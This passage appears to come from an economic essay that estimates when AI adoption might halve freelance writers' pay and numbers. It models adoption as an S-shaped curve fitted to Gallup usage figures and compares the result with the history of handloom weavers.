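- Pay halves when half of all employees use AI at least a few times a week, because enough customers can then threaten to do without a freelancer.
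- The number of freelancers halves when half of all employees work in organisations that AI has transformed, because those organisations no longer send the work out.
- AI use follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow at a steady rate.

On such a curve, the time until half of employees are users is:

years = −ln(odds now) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the odds)

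Gallup's figures for use at least a few times a week are 23% in August 2025 and 32% in August 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.299 to 0.471, a 1.58-fold increase. The formula gives 1.7 years until pay halves, which would be in spring 2028.

For transformed organisations, the estimate starts from the 7% of employees in mid-2026, or odds of about 0.074. There is no reliable growth rate for this measure. If its odds grow as fast as those of daily use, which rose 1.71-fold in a year, the share reaches half in 4.8 years, and the number of freelancers halves in 2031. Reorganisation could easily be only half as fast, in which case the number would not halve until 2036. If AI becomes much more capable in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, reorganisation might go twice as fast from 2028, and the number would halve in 2029.

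| Method | Pay halves | Number halves |
|---|---|---|
| Weavers' dates, with 1806 as 2022 | 2034 | 2056 |
| Weavers' dates, with 1785 as 2012 | 2045 | 2067 |
| Weavers' dates, with 1824 as 2022 | 2016 | 2038 |
| Present adoption rates | 2028 | 2031 |
| The same, with reorganisation half as fast | 2028 | 2036 |
| The same, with reorganisation twice as fast from 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |

The methods give very different estimates for 2036. Copying the weavers' dates from 1806 gives 130,000 freelancers earning about $410 a week, because the number of weavers was still growing in 1820. Using present adoption rates gives only 50,000, even if reorganisation is slow.

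The 2028 date for pay to halve is probably too early. Hui and colleagues found that writing freelancers on Upwork earned only about 5% less after ChatGPT's release, so pay would have to fall much faster to halve by then. The date also depends heavily on a guess about the share of users at which pay halves. If that share were a third, pay should have halved by October 2026. If customers need to use AI every day before they can do without a freelancer, the date moves to autumn 2029.

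The dates for the fall in the number of freelance writers depend on how quickly writers leave the trade as well as on customers. If careers last thirty years and ages are evenly spread, retirement would remove only about a sixth of them in five years. For their number to halve by 2031, another third would have to find different work or give up. Finding different work is harder if AI is also reducing the number of other writing jobs.
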